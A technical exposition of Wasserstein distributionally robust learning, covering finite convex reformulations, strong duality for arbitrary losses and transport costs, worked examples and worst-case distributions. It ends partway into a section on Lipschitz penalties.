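# Distributionally robust learning with nonconvex losses and general transport costs

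## The robust learning problem and why convexity was assumed

Distributionally robust learning trains predictive models for use on data that may differ from the training data. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on a sample, whereas robust training looks for the model with the smallest average error after an imaginary adversary has changed the data distribution for the worse, within fixed limits. The approach grew out of operations research, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Later versions let the adversary pick any distribution close to the observed sample, with closeness often measured by the cost of transporting probability from the observed data points to new ones.

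The best-known exact results for this transport version assume that the loss and the transport cost have convenient shapes, which suit linear models but are a poor fit for neural networks.

### From ordinary training to a min-max problem

Write $z$ for a data point (in regression, an input $x$ together with its label $y$), $\theta$ for the parameters of a model, and $\ell(\theta, z)$ for the loss, the error of that model on $z$. Ordinary training takes a sample $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_N$ and minimises the average loss

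$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(\theta, \hat z_i).$$

This is the expected loss under the reference distribution $\hat P$, which gives each training point weight $1/N$.

For a fixed model, the average loss on a fair sample is an unbiased estimate of the true expected loss. But training picks the model after seeing the sample, so it favours models whose loss on that sample happens to be low. Among a hundred models with the same true error, the one with the lowest sample error looks best but is no better than the rest. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, discuss this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, and show that the training loss of the chosen model on average underestimates its true expected loss.

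A shift in the data does more damage. The model may be trained on one hospital's patients and used on another's, or someone may tamper with its inputs. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of deep networks that misclassify images after nearly invisible changes. A low average loss over $\hat P$ does not protect against such shifts, because it measures the loss only at the training points, not between or beyond them.

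The robust learner therefore solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal B_\varepsilon(\hat P)} \mathbb E_{Z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta, Z)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal B_\varepsilon(\hat P)$ is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions to protect against. For a fixed model, the inner supremum is the worst-case loss.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

To build the ambiguity set, we need a transport cost for changing $\hat P$ into another distribution $Q$. This cost is defined using couplings. A coupling is a joint distribution $\pi$ of a pair $(Z, \hat Z)$ in which $Z$ has distribution $Q$ and $\hat Z$ has distribution $\hat P$. It describes how to move the weight of $\hat P$ to obtain $Q$. For example, if the training points are $-1$, $0$ and $2$, each with weight one third, a coupling might leave the weight at $-1$ and $2$ in place and move half of the weight at $0$ to $1$.

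Let the transport cost $c(z, \hat z)$ be the price of moving one unit of probability from $\hat z$ to $z$. The optimal transport discrepancy is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

$$d_c(Q, \hat P) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(Z,\hat Z)\sim\pi}\big[c(Z, \hat Z)\big].$$

The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ on the support $\mathcal Z$ (the set of possible data points) with $d_c(Q, \hat P) \le \varepsilon$. The adversary's budget is $\varepsilon$, measured in units of $c$.

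The cost must be nonnegative and must equal zero exactly when $z = \hat z$. It need not be symmetric, and it may be infinite for moves that make no sense, such as changing the label of a training image. Most of the literature uses a power of a norm, $c(z, \hat z) = \|z - \hat z\|^p$ with $p \ge 1$. The $p$-th root of the discrepancy is then the Wasserstein-$p$ distance, which is a metric between distributions, so a Wasserstein-$p$ ball of radius $r$ corresponds to a budget of $r^p$.

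Transport has a clear advantage over limits that only let the adversary reweight the training points, because a large enough transport ball around the sample contains the true distribution even if that distribution has a density. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, observe that a ball around the sample in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of reweighting) contains such a distribution with probability zero.

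### Two meanings of "convex loss"

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, and concave if the segment never goes above it. The loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ has two arguments, so "convex loss" is ambiguous. "Convex in the parameters" means convex as a function of $\theta$ with the data point $z$ fixed, and "convex in the data" means convex as a function of $z$ with $\theta$ fixed.

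The absolute error of linear regression, $|y - \theta^\top x|$, is convex in the parameters for fixed data and convex in the data for fixed parameters. If we replace $x$ by fixed nonlinear features $\phi(x)$, the loss stays convex in the parameters but can take almost any shape as a function of $x$. If we instead replace the slope in one-dimensional regression by a product of two weights, as in a two-layer linear network, the loss $|y - \theta_1\theta_2 x|$ is still convex in the data but no longer convex in the parameters.

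The learner minimises over $\theta$, and convexity in $\theta$ helps because every local minimum of a convex function is global. The adversary maximises over $z$, which is easier when the loss is concave in $z$, so a loss that is convex in the data makes the adversary's problem harder to solve. Convexity in the data matters for a different result, in which the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus the budget times the loss's Lipschitz constant (its largest rate of change).

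### The finite convex program

The worst-case loss is a supremum over infinitely many distributions. Early methods attacked it with global optimisation, which was slow and could miss the optimum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that it equals the optimal value of a finite convex program under these assumptions:

- For the given $\theta$, the loss is a maximum of finitely many pieces, $\ell(\theta, z) = \max_{k \le K} \ell_k(\theta, z)$, and each piece is concave in $z$ (and upper semicontinuous, a mild technical condition).
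- The transport cost is a norm, $c(z, \hat z) = \|z - \hat z\|$.
- The support $\mathcal Z$ is closed and convex.

Their derivation starts from the transport plans. Any coupling with the sample splits up by origin: for each training point $\hat z_i$ there is a distribution $Q_i$ that records where its probability goes. So the adversary's problem is to choose $Q_1, \dots, Q_N$ to

$$\text{maximise } \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb E_{Q_i}[\ell(\theta, Z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb E_{Q_i}\big[\|Z - \hat z_i\|\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

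This step uses only the finiteness of the sample.

The second step turns the budget into a price. Let $\lambda \ge 0$ be the multiplier, the charge per unit of transport cost. At a fixed price the adversary gains nothing by spreading $Q_i$ out, since it can do as well by sending all the probability to the point with the best loss net of cost. The problem becomes

$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \lambda\varepsilon + \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N\ \sup_{z \in \mathcal Z}\big\{\ell(\theta, z) - \lambda\|z - \hat z_i\|\big\}.$$

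The supremum inside the sum is the c-transform of the loss at $\hat z_i$. The budget and penalty versions are equal by strong duality, which holds much more generally than under the three assumptions above.

The distributions have now disappeared, but each c-transform still hides a search over all of $\mathcal Z$. Here the finite maximum comes in. To keep the c-transform at $\hat z_i$ below a number $s_i$, it is enough to keep it below $s_i$ for every piece separately:

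$$\sup_{z \in \mathcal Z}\big\{\ell_k(\theta, z) - \lambda\|z - \hat z_i\|\big\} \le s_i \qquad \text{for each } k \le K.$$

Each of these suprema is taken of a concave function over a convex set. This requires all three assumptions: the piece is concave, the cost subtracted from it is convex, and the support is convex.

The last step removes the supremum over $z$, which still stands for infinitely many constraints. A norm is itself a maximum of linear functions,

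$$\lambda\|z - \hat z_i\| = \max_{\|u\|_* \le \lambda}\ \langle u,\, z - \hat z_i\rangle,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm (the Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the 1-norm and the ∞-norm are dual to each other). Subtracting this maximum is the same as taking a minimum over $u$, so the constraint has a minimum over $u$ inside a supremum over $z$. A classical minimax theorem allows the two to swap places, because the expression is concave in $z$ and linear in $u$, and $u$ ranges over a bounded ball. After the swap the constraint only requires that some suitable $u$ exist, so $u$ can join the unknowns. The program is

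$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\lambda,\, s_i,\, u_{ik}}\quad & \lambda\varepsilon + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}\big\{\ell_k(\theta,z) - \langle u_{ik}, z\rangle\big\} + \langle u_{ik}, \hat z_i\rangle \le s_i,\\
& \|u_{ik}\|_* \le \lambda \qquad \text{for all } i \le N,\ k \le K.
\end{aligned}$$

The remaining supremum over $z$ is a convex conjugate, which is convex in $u_{ik}$ and has a closed formula for many functions. If the pieces are affine in the data, the support is a polytope, and the norm is the 1-norm or the ∞-norm, the problem is a linear program whose size grows with $N$ times $K$. When a piece is not concave, the swap can only raise the value, so the program gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

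So far $\theta$ has been fixed. Training also minimises over $\theta$, and this step requires convexity in the parameters. If every piece is convex in $\theta$ and the allowed parameters form a convex set, the constraints are jointly convex in all the unknowns, and a standard solver finds the best robust model. Otherwise, the program still evaluates any given model exactly, but the search for the best one can get stuck in a local minimum.

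Later work relaxed the cost assumption. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues gives a version for every power $p \ge 1$ of a norm. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues gives a version for any cost that is convex in $z$ for each fixed $\hat z$, and credits it to Zhen and co-authors. A term with the conjugate of the cost then replaces the dual-norm constraint, and the rest of the argument barely changes.

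A companion program recovers a worst-case distribution by splitting each training point into at most $K$ parts. But with a norm cost and an unbounded support, a worst-case distribution may not exist. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a single data point at $0$ and the loss $\max\{0, z - 1\}$. The adversary can move a fraction $1/n$ of the probability to the point $\varepsilon n$. This uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of $\varepsilon - 1/n$ for large $n$, so the supremum is $\varepsilon$, but no distribution attains it.

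### A worked case

In a simple example, the loss is $|z|$, the training points are $-1$, $0$ and $2$, the transport cost is $|z - \hat z|$, the budget is $0.5$, and the support is the whole real line. The average loss on the training points is $(1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1$.

The loss is the maximum of two linear pieces, $z$ and $-z$. For the piece $z$, the supremum of $z - uz$ over the real line is infinite unless $u = 1$, in which case it is zero and the constraint reads $\hat z_i \le s_i$. For the piece $-z$ the same reasoning forces $u = -1$ and $-\hat z_i \le s_i$. Both choices of $u$ have absolute value 1, so $\lambda$ must be at least 1. The cheapest solution is $\lambda = 1$ and $s_i = |\hat z_i|$, with value

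$$1 \times 0.5 + \frac{1 + 0 + 2}{3} = 1.5.$$

An adversary can achieve this by moving the point at $2$ to $3.5$. The transport cost is $1.5/3 = 0.5$, which is the whole budget, and the average loss rises to $(1 + 0 + 3.5)/3 = 1.5$. Moving every point half a unit away from zero has the same transport cost and gives the same average loss.

The support affects the worst-case loss when it limits how far the adversary can move the data. Suppose the data are confined to the interval from $-1$ to $2$ and the budget is raised to 1. On the whole line, the worst-case loss would be 2. Inside the interval, the adversary's best first move is to take the point at $0$ to $2$, which uses $2/3$ of the budget and adds $2/3$ to the average loss. The only profitable move left is to carry probability from $-1$ to $2$, a distance of 3 that raises the loss by only 1. The remaining budget of $1/3$ is enough to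 move a third of that point's weight, which adds $1/9$ to the average loss. The worst-case loss is therefore $16/9$, about $1.78$, and the optimal multiplier, which is the marginal increase in worst-case loss per unit of budget, drops from $1$ to $1/3$. The finite program handles this case easily because the loss has only two pieces. For general convex losses on a restricted support, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found no comparably simple exact formula.

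### Where the computation becomes hard

It is a little surprising that any of this is tractable, because even deciding whether a distribution belongs to the ambiguity set can be #P-hard. Shafiee and colleagues note that this is true even when the reference distribution is discrete. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any NP problem. According to the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, computing the Wasserstein distance is #P-hard even between a distribution on two points and a uniform distribution on a cube.

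Computing the distance between two distributions can be hard even when both are discrete. Given an explicit list of the atoms of both distributions, the distance is the value of a finite linear program (*Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, 2026). But a distribution with a short description can have a very large number of atoms. For example, a vector of $d$ independent fair coin flips has $2^d$ atoms. In *Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard*, Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2022) prove that computing the distance between such a vector's distribution and one with two atoms is #P-hard, even approximately.

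The finite program avoids this difficulty because it computes the worst-case loss from the dual side, where only the training points appear, and never tests membership. Whether that computation is tractable depends on the shape of the loss, and convexity in the data is not enough to guarantee it. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues considers the loss $\mu^\top z + \|\Sigma^{1/2} z\|_2$, which is convex in the data, on the whole space with the ∞-norm as cost. The worst-case loss is then the average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the Lipschitz constant. But the Lipschitz constant is the largest 1-norm of any point in an ellipsoid, which is NP-hard to compute.

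Even with a convex loss and a bounded support, the worst-case loss can be hard to compute. Suppose the support is the cube $[-1,1]^d$ and the budget is large enough to reach every distribution on it. The worst-case loss is then the largest loss on the cube. A convex quadratic loss reaches its maximum at a corner, but finding that corner among the $2^d$ candidates is NP-hard, because the problem includes max-cut (splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them).

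### What the assumptions cover and exclude

For a fixed model, even some nonconvex losses meet the requirement of concave pieces. The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, meets it whenever the error-free region is an open polytope, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn write out the program for that case. Truncated losses, which stop growing at some cap $\tau$ so that outliers count for less, can also meet it. For example, with residual $r = y - \theta^\top x$, the truncated absolute loss $\min\{|r|, \tau\}$ is the larger of $\min\{r, \tau\}$ and $\min\{-r, \tau\}$, both concave in the data. Training is harder because neither loss is convex in the parameters. In the 0-1 program, the coefficients of the decision boundary multiply other unknowns, so the problem becomes nonconvex when the learner can choose those coefficients.

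Neural networks meet neither condition. Their loss is not convex in the weights, and as a function of the data it needs far too many concave pieces. A deep network of rectified linear units (which pass positive inputs and block negative ones) can produce a sawtooth whose number of equal peaks grows exponentially with depth. A concave piece that touched two of those peaks would lie above the valley between them, so each peak needs its own piece and $K$ grows exponentially as well. Kuhn and his co-authors call the piecewise assumption unrestrictive because finitely many concave pieces can approximate any continuous loss on a bounded closed set. That understates the computational difficulty, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in a 2024 survey that the number of pieces may be large.

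The original theorem allows only norms as transport costs, and the extensions add powers of norms and other costs convex in $z$. They still exclude capped distances, constant costs for any change, and most distances between the internal features that a neural network computes from two images. The theorem also excludes supports with gaps, such as those of categorical data, unless the adversary cannot change the coordinates with gaps.

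The program therefore gives exact robust training mostly for linear models with piecewise linear convex losses, namely regression with absolute or quantile error and support vector machines with fixed labels. For fixed classifiers whose error-free regions are polytopes, and for fixed linear models with truncated absolute loss, it gives an exact evaluation but does not guarantee optimal training. For quadratic losses with squared Euclidean cost and unrestricted support, the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues gives a separate, exact semidefinite program (a convex program over matrices) for the worst-case loss, even when the quadratic curves upward in some directions and downward in others. For a loss with nonconcave pieces, the finite program is an upper bound, usable only if one can compute the conjugates.

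## Duality for arbitrary losses and transport costs

The derivation of the finite convex program replaced the adversary's budget with a penalty on transport cost. This step works for essentially any loss and any transport cost, including the loss of a neural network. It does not require the loss to have concave pieces or the transport cost to be a norm.

Fix the model and write $V(\varepsilon)$ for its worst-case loss with budget $\varepsilon$. Strong duality means that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

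$$V(\varepsilon) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}\big\{\ell(\theta,z) - \lambda c(z,\hat z_i)\big\}\Big\}.$$

The left side is a search over all distributions in the ambiguity set, while the right side searches only over a single number, the multiplier $\lambda$, with one c-transform for each data point. If the reference distribution is not empirical, an expectation replaces the average over data points.

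Half of the theorem is easy. By definition, the c-transform at $\hat z$ is at least $\ell(\theta,z) - \lambda c(z,\hat z)$ for every destination $z$. Averaging this over any transport plan that stays within the budget gives

$$\lambda\varepsilon + \text{average c-transform}\ \ge\ \text{expected loss} + \lambda\,(\varepsilon - \text{cost of the plan})\ \ge\ \text{expected loss}.$$

So every $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This is called weak duality. It is harder to prove that the best $\lambda$ makes the bound equal to the worst-case loss.

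### The threshold example from both sides

Suppose the loss is 1 if $|z| \ge 1$ and 0 otherwise, so it is neither convex nor continuous in $z$. Suppose also that all the data lie at 0, the transport cost is squared distance, and the budget is 0.25. The average loss on the sample is then 0.

The adversary can increase the expected loss only by moving probability to points with $|z| \ge 1$. The transport cost per unit of probability moved there is at least $1^2 = 1$, so a budget of 0.25 allows at most a quarter of the mass to move. Moving a quarter from 0 to 1 attains this bound, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.25.

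On the dual side, the c-transform at 0 compares two options. Staying at 0 yields 0, and moving to 1 yields $1 - \lambda$, so the c-transform is $\max\{0, 1-\lambda\}$. The dual objective is therefore

$$0.25\,\lambda + \max\{0,\,1-\lambda\},$$

which falls from 1 to 0.25 as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1 and rises afterwards. The minimum is 0.25, at $\lambda = 1$. At that price the adversary is indifferent between leaving the mass at 0 and moving it to 1, so moving only a quarter of it can be optimal. At any lower price it would move everything, and at any higher price nothing.

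The same calculation for other budgets gives $V(\varepsilon) = \min\{\varepsilon, 1\}$.

### Which losses and costs qualify

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, wanted to bound expectations over whole random paths, such as the probability that an insurer's reserves ever run out, so they needed a duality theorem that did not depend on the geometry of $\mathbb R^d$. Their theorem holds on any Polish space (a complete metric space with a countable dense subset), such as $\mathbb R^d$, a countable set or the space of continuous paths. The loss must be upper semicontinuous (roughly, it takes the higher value wherever it jumps) and the transport cost lower semicontinuous (it takes the lower value).

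A few days after the first version of that paper appeared, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) published a very similar theorem, for costs that are powers of a metric, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. They also assumed an upper semicontinuous loss at first, but dropped this condition in a later version, noting that it helps to guarantee a worst-case distribution but that duality does not need it. For example, suppose the loss in the threshold example is changed to be 1 only when $|z|$ is strictly greater than 1. The adversary must then move mass slightly past 1, at a cost slightly above 1 per unit. The dual value is still 0.25, and the adversary can bring the expected loss as close to it as it likes, but no distribution attains it.

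Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) prove the most general version in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They allow any measurable loss and any measurable transport cost, which in practice means any function one can program, provided that the average loss under the reference distribution is not $-\infty$ and the transport cost from any point to itself is zero. The remaining condition, interchangeability, is necessary and sufficient for duality, and it holds for every finite sample.

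| | Loss as a function of the data | Transport cost | Data space | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | maximum of finitely many concave pieces | norm | convex subset of $\mathbb R^d$ | sample |
| Blanchet and Murthy | upper semicontinuous | lower semicontinuous | Polish | any |
| Gao and Kleywegt, later version | any measurable | power of a metric | Polish | any |
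| Zhang and colleagues | any measurable | any measurable | any, given interchangeability | any, given interchangeability |

The conditions in the first row buy more than duality, because they also make the c-transforms computable.

The freedom to choose the cost is useful in machine learning. The cost may even be zero between different points, although the usual definition rules this out. For example, a cost based on a network's internal features is zero between two images that produce the same features, so the adversary can swap one for the other at zero transport cost. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) generalizes further by using several lower semicontinuous costs at once, with a vector of budgets. Related dualities exist for ambiguity sets built from kernels and for sets with moment constraints.

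### Why there is no gap

Earlier proofs relied on infinite-dimensional convex duality or on long approximation arguments. Zhang and colleagues treat the worst-case loss as a function of the budget, so they need only the duality of functions of one variable.

They first show that $V$ is concave. Take a distribution $Q_0$ that the adversary can reach with budget $\varepsilon_0$ and a distribution $Q_1$ that it can reach with budget $\varepsilon_1$. Mixing them with weights $1-t$ and $t$ mixes their expected losses in the same proportion. Mixing their transport plans does the same to the costs, so the adversary can reach the mixture with budget $(1-t)\varepsilon_0 + t\varepsilon_1$. Hence

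$$V\big((1-t)\varepsilon_0 + t\varepsilon_1\big) \ \ge\ (1-t)V(\varepsilon_0) + tV(\varepsilon_1).$$

The adversary's problem is convex in the distribution even when the loss is not convex in the data, because an expectation is linear in the distribution for any loss.

Next, suppose the adversary can buy as much budget as it wants at price $\lambda$. Its best net result is

$$R(\lambda) = \sup_{\varepsilon\ge0}\big\{V(\varepsilon) - \lambda\varepsilon\big\},$$

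which is, up to signs, the Legendre transform of $V$. An adversary that has settled on a distribution $Q$ buys exactly the budget needed to reach it, so this is the same as the penalised problem

$$R(\lambda) = \sup_{Q}\big\{\mathbb E_{Q}[\ell(\theta,Z)] - \lambda\, d_c(Q,\hat P)\big\}.$$

Geometrically, the line $\lambda\varepsilon + R(\lambda)$ is the lowest line of slope $\lambda$ that lies on or above the graph of $V$. A concave function is the lower envelope of such lines, except possibly at the end of its domain. Therefore

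$$V(\varepsilon) = \min_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\varepsilon + R(\lambda)\big\}\qquad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0.$$

If $V$ were not concave, the envelope would pass above its dips and leave a gap.

It remains to compute $R(\lambda)$. The discrepancy $d_c$ is the cost of the cheapest plan, and subtracting an infimum is the same as adding a supremum. The search over $Q$ and the search over plans therefore merge into one:

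$$R(\lambda) = \sup_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(Z,\hat Z)\sim\pi}\big[\ell(\theta,Z) - \lambda c(Z,\hat Z)\big].$$

The only constraint left on $\pi$ is that $\hat Z$ must follow the reference distribution. Nothing now ties the destination of one data point to that of another, so the adversary can choose the best destination for each point separately:

$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb E_{\hat Z\sim\hat P}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}\big\{\ell(\theta,z) - \lambda c(z,\hat Z)\big\}\Big].$$

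Substituting this into the formula for $V$ gives the theorem.

### When the supremum can move inside the expectation

The last step swaps a supremum over plans with an expectation over starting points. The requirement that this swap be valid is called interchangeability, and it always holds for a finite sample. For each of the $N$ points, the adversary can pick a destination whose net value is arbitrarily close to the supremum (or arbitrarily large, if the supremum is infinite), and these $N$ choices together form a transport plan.

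Two problems can arise when the reference distribution is spread over a continuum of points, as a Gaussian is. The c-transform may be too irregular to have an expectation, or there may be no way to combine good destinations for uncountably many points into one measurable plan. Zhang and colleagues show that interchangeability holds for all admissible losses and costs if and only if neither problem can occur. Standard theorems rule out both problems on every Polish space. For costs that are powers of a metric, any metric space is enough if the reference distribution is tight, meaning that compact sets carry all but an arbitrarily small part of its mass.

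The condition fails only on pathological data spaces that no one uses to train models. For example, take the interval $[0,1]$ and a subset $A$ with no well-defined length. Give each point of $A$ a twin outside the interval. The loss is 1 on the twins and 0 elsewhere, and the only move allowed is from a point to its twin, at cost 1. For $\lambda < 1$, the c-transform is then $1-\lambda$ on $A$ and 0 on the rest of the interval. Its average under a uniform reference distribution does not exist, so the dual formula is undefined.

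A more practical exception is a budget of zero. The theorem requires $\varepsilon > 0$ because $V$ can jump at zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else, with all the data at the origin and distance as the transport cost. With no budget the worst-case loss is 0, but with any positive budget the adversary can move all the mass off the origin and raise the loss to 1. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the dual formula gives 1 instead of the correct value, 0.

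The proof fails at its first step if the limit applies to the largest movement instead of the average movement. In the threshold example, the worst-case loss is 0 when the limit is below 1 and jumps to 1 when the limit reaches 1, so it is not concave in the limit and no multiplier can reproduce it. For this pointwise attack, a simpler formula gives the worst-case loss as the average, over the data points, of the largest loss within reach of each. Zhang and colleagues prove this formula for continuous costs on Polish spaces and give a counterexample with a discontinuous cost. Their data lie along the left edge of a square, and the loss is 1 on the right edge. Every move from the left edge to the right costs more than 101, but some transport plans bring the largest cost as close to 101 as desired. With a limit of exactly 101, the worst-case loss is therefore 1, although the formula gives 0.

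### The form of the worst-case distribution

Suppose a worst-case distribution exists, and let $\lambda^*$ be an optimal multiplier. Equality must then hold throughout the weak-duality calculation, from which Blanchet and Murthy derive two consequences. First, all the probability transported from a data point $\hat z_i$ goes to points that maximise $\ell(\theta,z) - \lambda^* c(z,\hat z_i)$. Second, if $\lambda^*$ is positive, the adversary uses its whole budget. If $\lambda^*$ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to points where the loss is highest.

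The same calculation measures how far any candidate plan is from optimal. For a given $\lambda$, the dual value exceeds the plan's expected loss by the average shortfall of its destinations from the c-transform, plus $\lambda$ times the unused budget. In the threshold example, a plan that moves only 0.2 of the mass to 1 has destinations that attain the c-transform at $\lambda = 1$, but it leaves 0.05 of the budget unused, so its expected loss is 0.05 below the dual value.

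If every data point has a single best destination at the multiplier $\lambda^*$, the worst-case distribution is unique and moves each point as a whole. A point can be split only when several destinations tie for best. Always choosing the nearest tied destination may use less than the transport budget, while always choosing the farthest may exceed it, so the adversary mixes the two to make the total transport cost equal the budget. Gao and Kleywegt use this idea in their proof of duality, which constructs distributions whose expected losses approach the dual value.

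They also show that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most $N+1$ support points, in which at most one data point splits in two and the rest move whole. This is because, once each point has a near and a far destination, the fractions to send to each solve a linear program with a single budget constraint, and such a program has a solution with at most one fraction strictly between 0 and 1. With ten training points at 0 in the threshold example, the adversary moves two of them and half the mass of a third to 1, and leaves the rest at 0.

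A single split among $N$ points matters little when $N$ is large. Gao and Kleywegt cut each data point into $K$ equal parts and let the adversary move each part only as a whole. If the loss grows at most linearly with distance and $\lambda^*$ lies above the loss's growth rate, defined below, the worst case under this restriction falls short of the true one by at most a constant divided by $NK$. The restricted problem is therefore nearly exact for large $N$ even with $K = 1$, where each data point has a single new location.

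For losses of 0 or 1, the adversary's best strategy is greedy. It moves data points into the region where the model errs in order of transport cost, lowest first. Suppose the threshold example has data points at 0, 0.5 and 0.8 instead. Moving them to 1 costs 1, 0.25 and 0.04 per unit of mass. An average budget of 0.25 gives a total of 0.75 over the three points. The adversary uses 0.29 to move the points at 0.8 and 0.5, and the remaining 0.46 to move 46% of the point at 0. The worst-case loss is $(1 + 1 + 0.46)/3 = 0.82$. The dual has the same value at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals $0.25 + (0 + 0.75 + 0.96)/3 = 0.82$.

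Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test for whether the worst-case error probability stays at or below a required rate $\beta$. When the budget is positive and the transport cost is a power of a metric, it does so if and only if the transport cost of moving the most vulnerable fraction $\beta$ of the data into error is at least the budget.

### Growth of the loss and existence

A worst-case distribution can fail to exist even for a continuous loss, because the adversary may do better by moving ever smaller amounts of mass ever farther away. Gao and Kleywegt measure this incentive by the growth rate $\kappa$, the limiting ratio of the increase in loss to the transport cost as the distance goes to infinity. If the multiplier $\lambda$ is below $\kappa$, the increase in loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost is unbounded, so the c-transform is infinite. Hence $\lambda^* \ge \kappa$.

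If the loss outgrows every multiple of the transport cost, $\kappa$ and the worst-case loss are infinite for every positive budget. This happens when the loss is a squared error and the cost is a norm, because moving a tiny fraction of the mass far enough makes the expected loss arbitrarily large at a negligible transport cost. The cost must therefore grow at least as fast as the loss, which for squared error means a power $p$ of at least 2.

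If $\lambda^* > \kappa$, then for very distant moves the increase in loss is smaller than $\lambda^*$ times the transport cost. The best destinations therefore lie within a bounded distance, and a worst-case distribution exists for any upper semicontinuous loss on $\mathbb R^d$. Bounded losses have growth rate $\kappa = 0$, so for them a worst-case distribution is guaranteed to exist unless $\lambda^* = 0$. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, grows at most linearly in the input for a ReLU network, so its growth rate is also 0 when the transport cost is squared Euclidean distance and the labels are fixed.

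In the borderline case $\lambda^* = \kappa$, a worst case may or may not exist. Suppose the data are at 0, the support is the half-line $z \ge 0$, and the cost is distance. The loss $z$ gains one unit per unit of distance, so moving all the mass to $\varepsilon$ is a worst case. The loss $\max\{0, z-1\}$ also has growth rate 1, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that it has no worst case. Its gain per unit of distance from 0 is always below 1 and approaches 1 only at infinity, so moving less mass farther can always increase the expected loss within the same transport budget.

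In general, the existence of a worst-case distribution at the borderline requires that the best destinations at price $\kappa$ can use up the budget. If $\kappa$ is positive, the average cost of reaching the nearest best destinations must be at most $\varepsilon$, and the average cost of reaching the farthest must be at least $\varepsilon$. If $\kappa$ is 0, only the first condition applies. For the loss $1 + z + 1/(z+1)$, with all the mass starting at 0, an early version of Gao and Kleywegt incorrectly lists moving all the mass to $\varepsilon$ as a worst case. This gives an expected loss of $1 + \varepsilon + 1/(\varepsilon+1)$, which is less than the dual value of $2 + \varepsilon$. Moving a fraction $1/n$ of the mass to $n\varepsilon$ approaches the dual value as $n$ grows, but no distribution attains it, because the only best destination at price 1 is 0.

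### The maximisation that remains

Duality reduces the search over distributions to a convex problem in one variable, $\lambda$. If the loss is convex in the parameters $\theta$, training remains convex, as in the finite program, but now jointly in $\theta$ and $\lambda$.

The supremum over $z$ remains difficult because each evaluation of the dual objective requires the global maximum of $\ell(\theta,z) - \lambda c(z,\hat z_i)$ for every data point. When the data space is a small finite set, one can try every candidate, and the whole problem becomes a linear program. For a 0-1 loss, it is enough to find the minimum transport cost from each data point to the region of error. For a deep network on images, the function to maximise has many local maxima in thousands of dimensions, and duality does not remove them.

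An incomplete search may return only a local maximum, which can only underestimate the c-transform, so the computed dual value may fall below the true worst-case loss. In the threshold example, the loss is flat at 0, so gradient ascent started there never moves. It gives a c-transform of 0 at every $\lambda$ and hence a worst-case loss of 0, when the true value is 0.25. A valid guarantee therefore requires an upper bound on the c-transform. Any such bound, at any $\lambda$, gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the expected loss under any distribution within the budget gives a lower bound.

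For finite samples and positive budgets, the identity is exact for every model with a measurable loss and any measurable transport cost that is zero when a point does not move. This includes deep networks, decision trees and classifiers under 0-1 loss. The computed value is exact when the maximisation over $z$ is global, an upper bound when one replaces each c-transform with an upper bound, and a heuristic estimate when the maximisation is only local, as it usually is for neural networks.

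## When the worst-case loss equals a Lipschitz penalty

The dual problem still requires a global maximisation over $z$ for every data point, which is intractable for most nonconvex losses. An upper bound on the worst-case loss avoids this maximisation. If the loss rises by at most $L$ per unit of transport cost, an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the expected loss by at most $L\varepsilon$, whatever the shape of the loss. The worst-case loss is therefore at most the average training loss plus a penalty of $L\varepsilon$, and for a surprising number of models it equals this bound.

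### The upper bound

With the model fixed, let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss relative to the transport cost:

$$L = \sup_{z \neq \hat z}\ \frac{\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta,\hat z)}{c(z,\hat z)}.$$

Moves of infinite cost count as a ratio of zero, and moves of zero cost must not raise the loss. For any transport plan within the budget,

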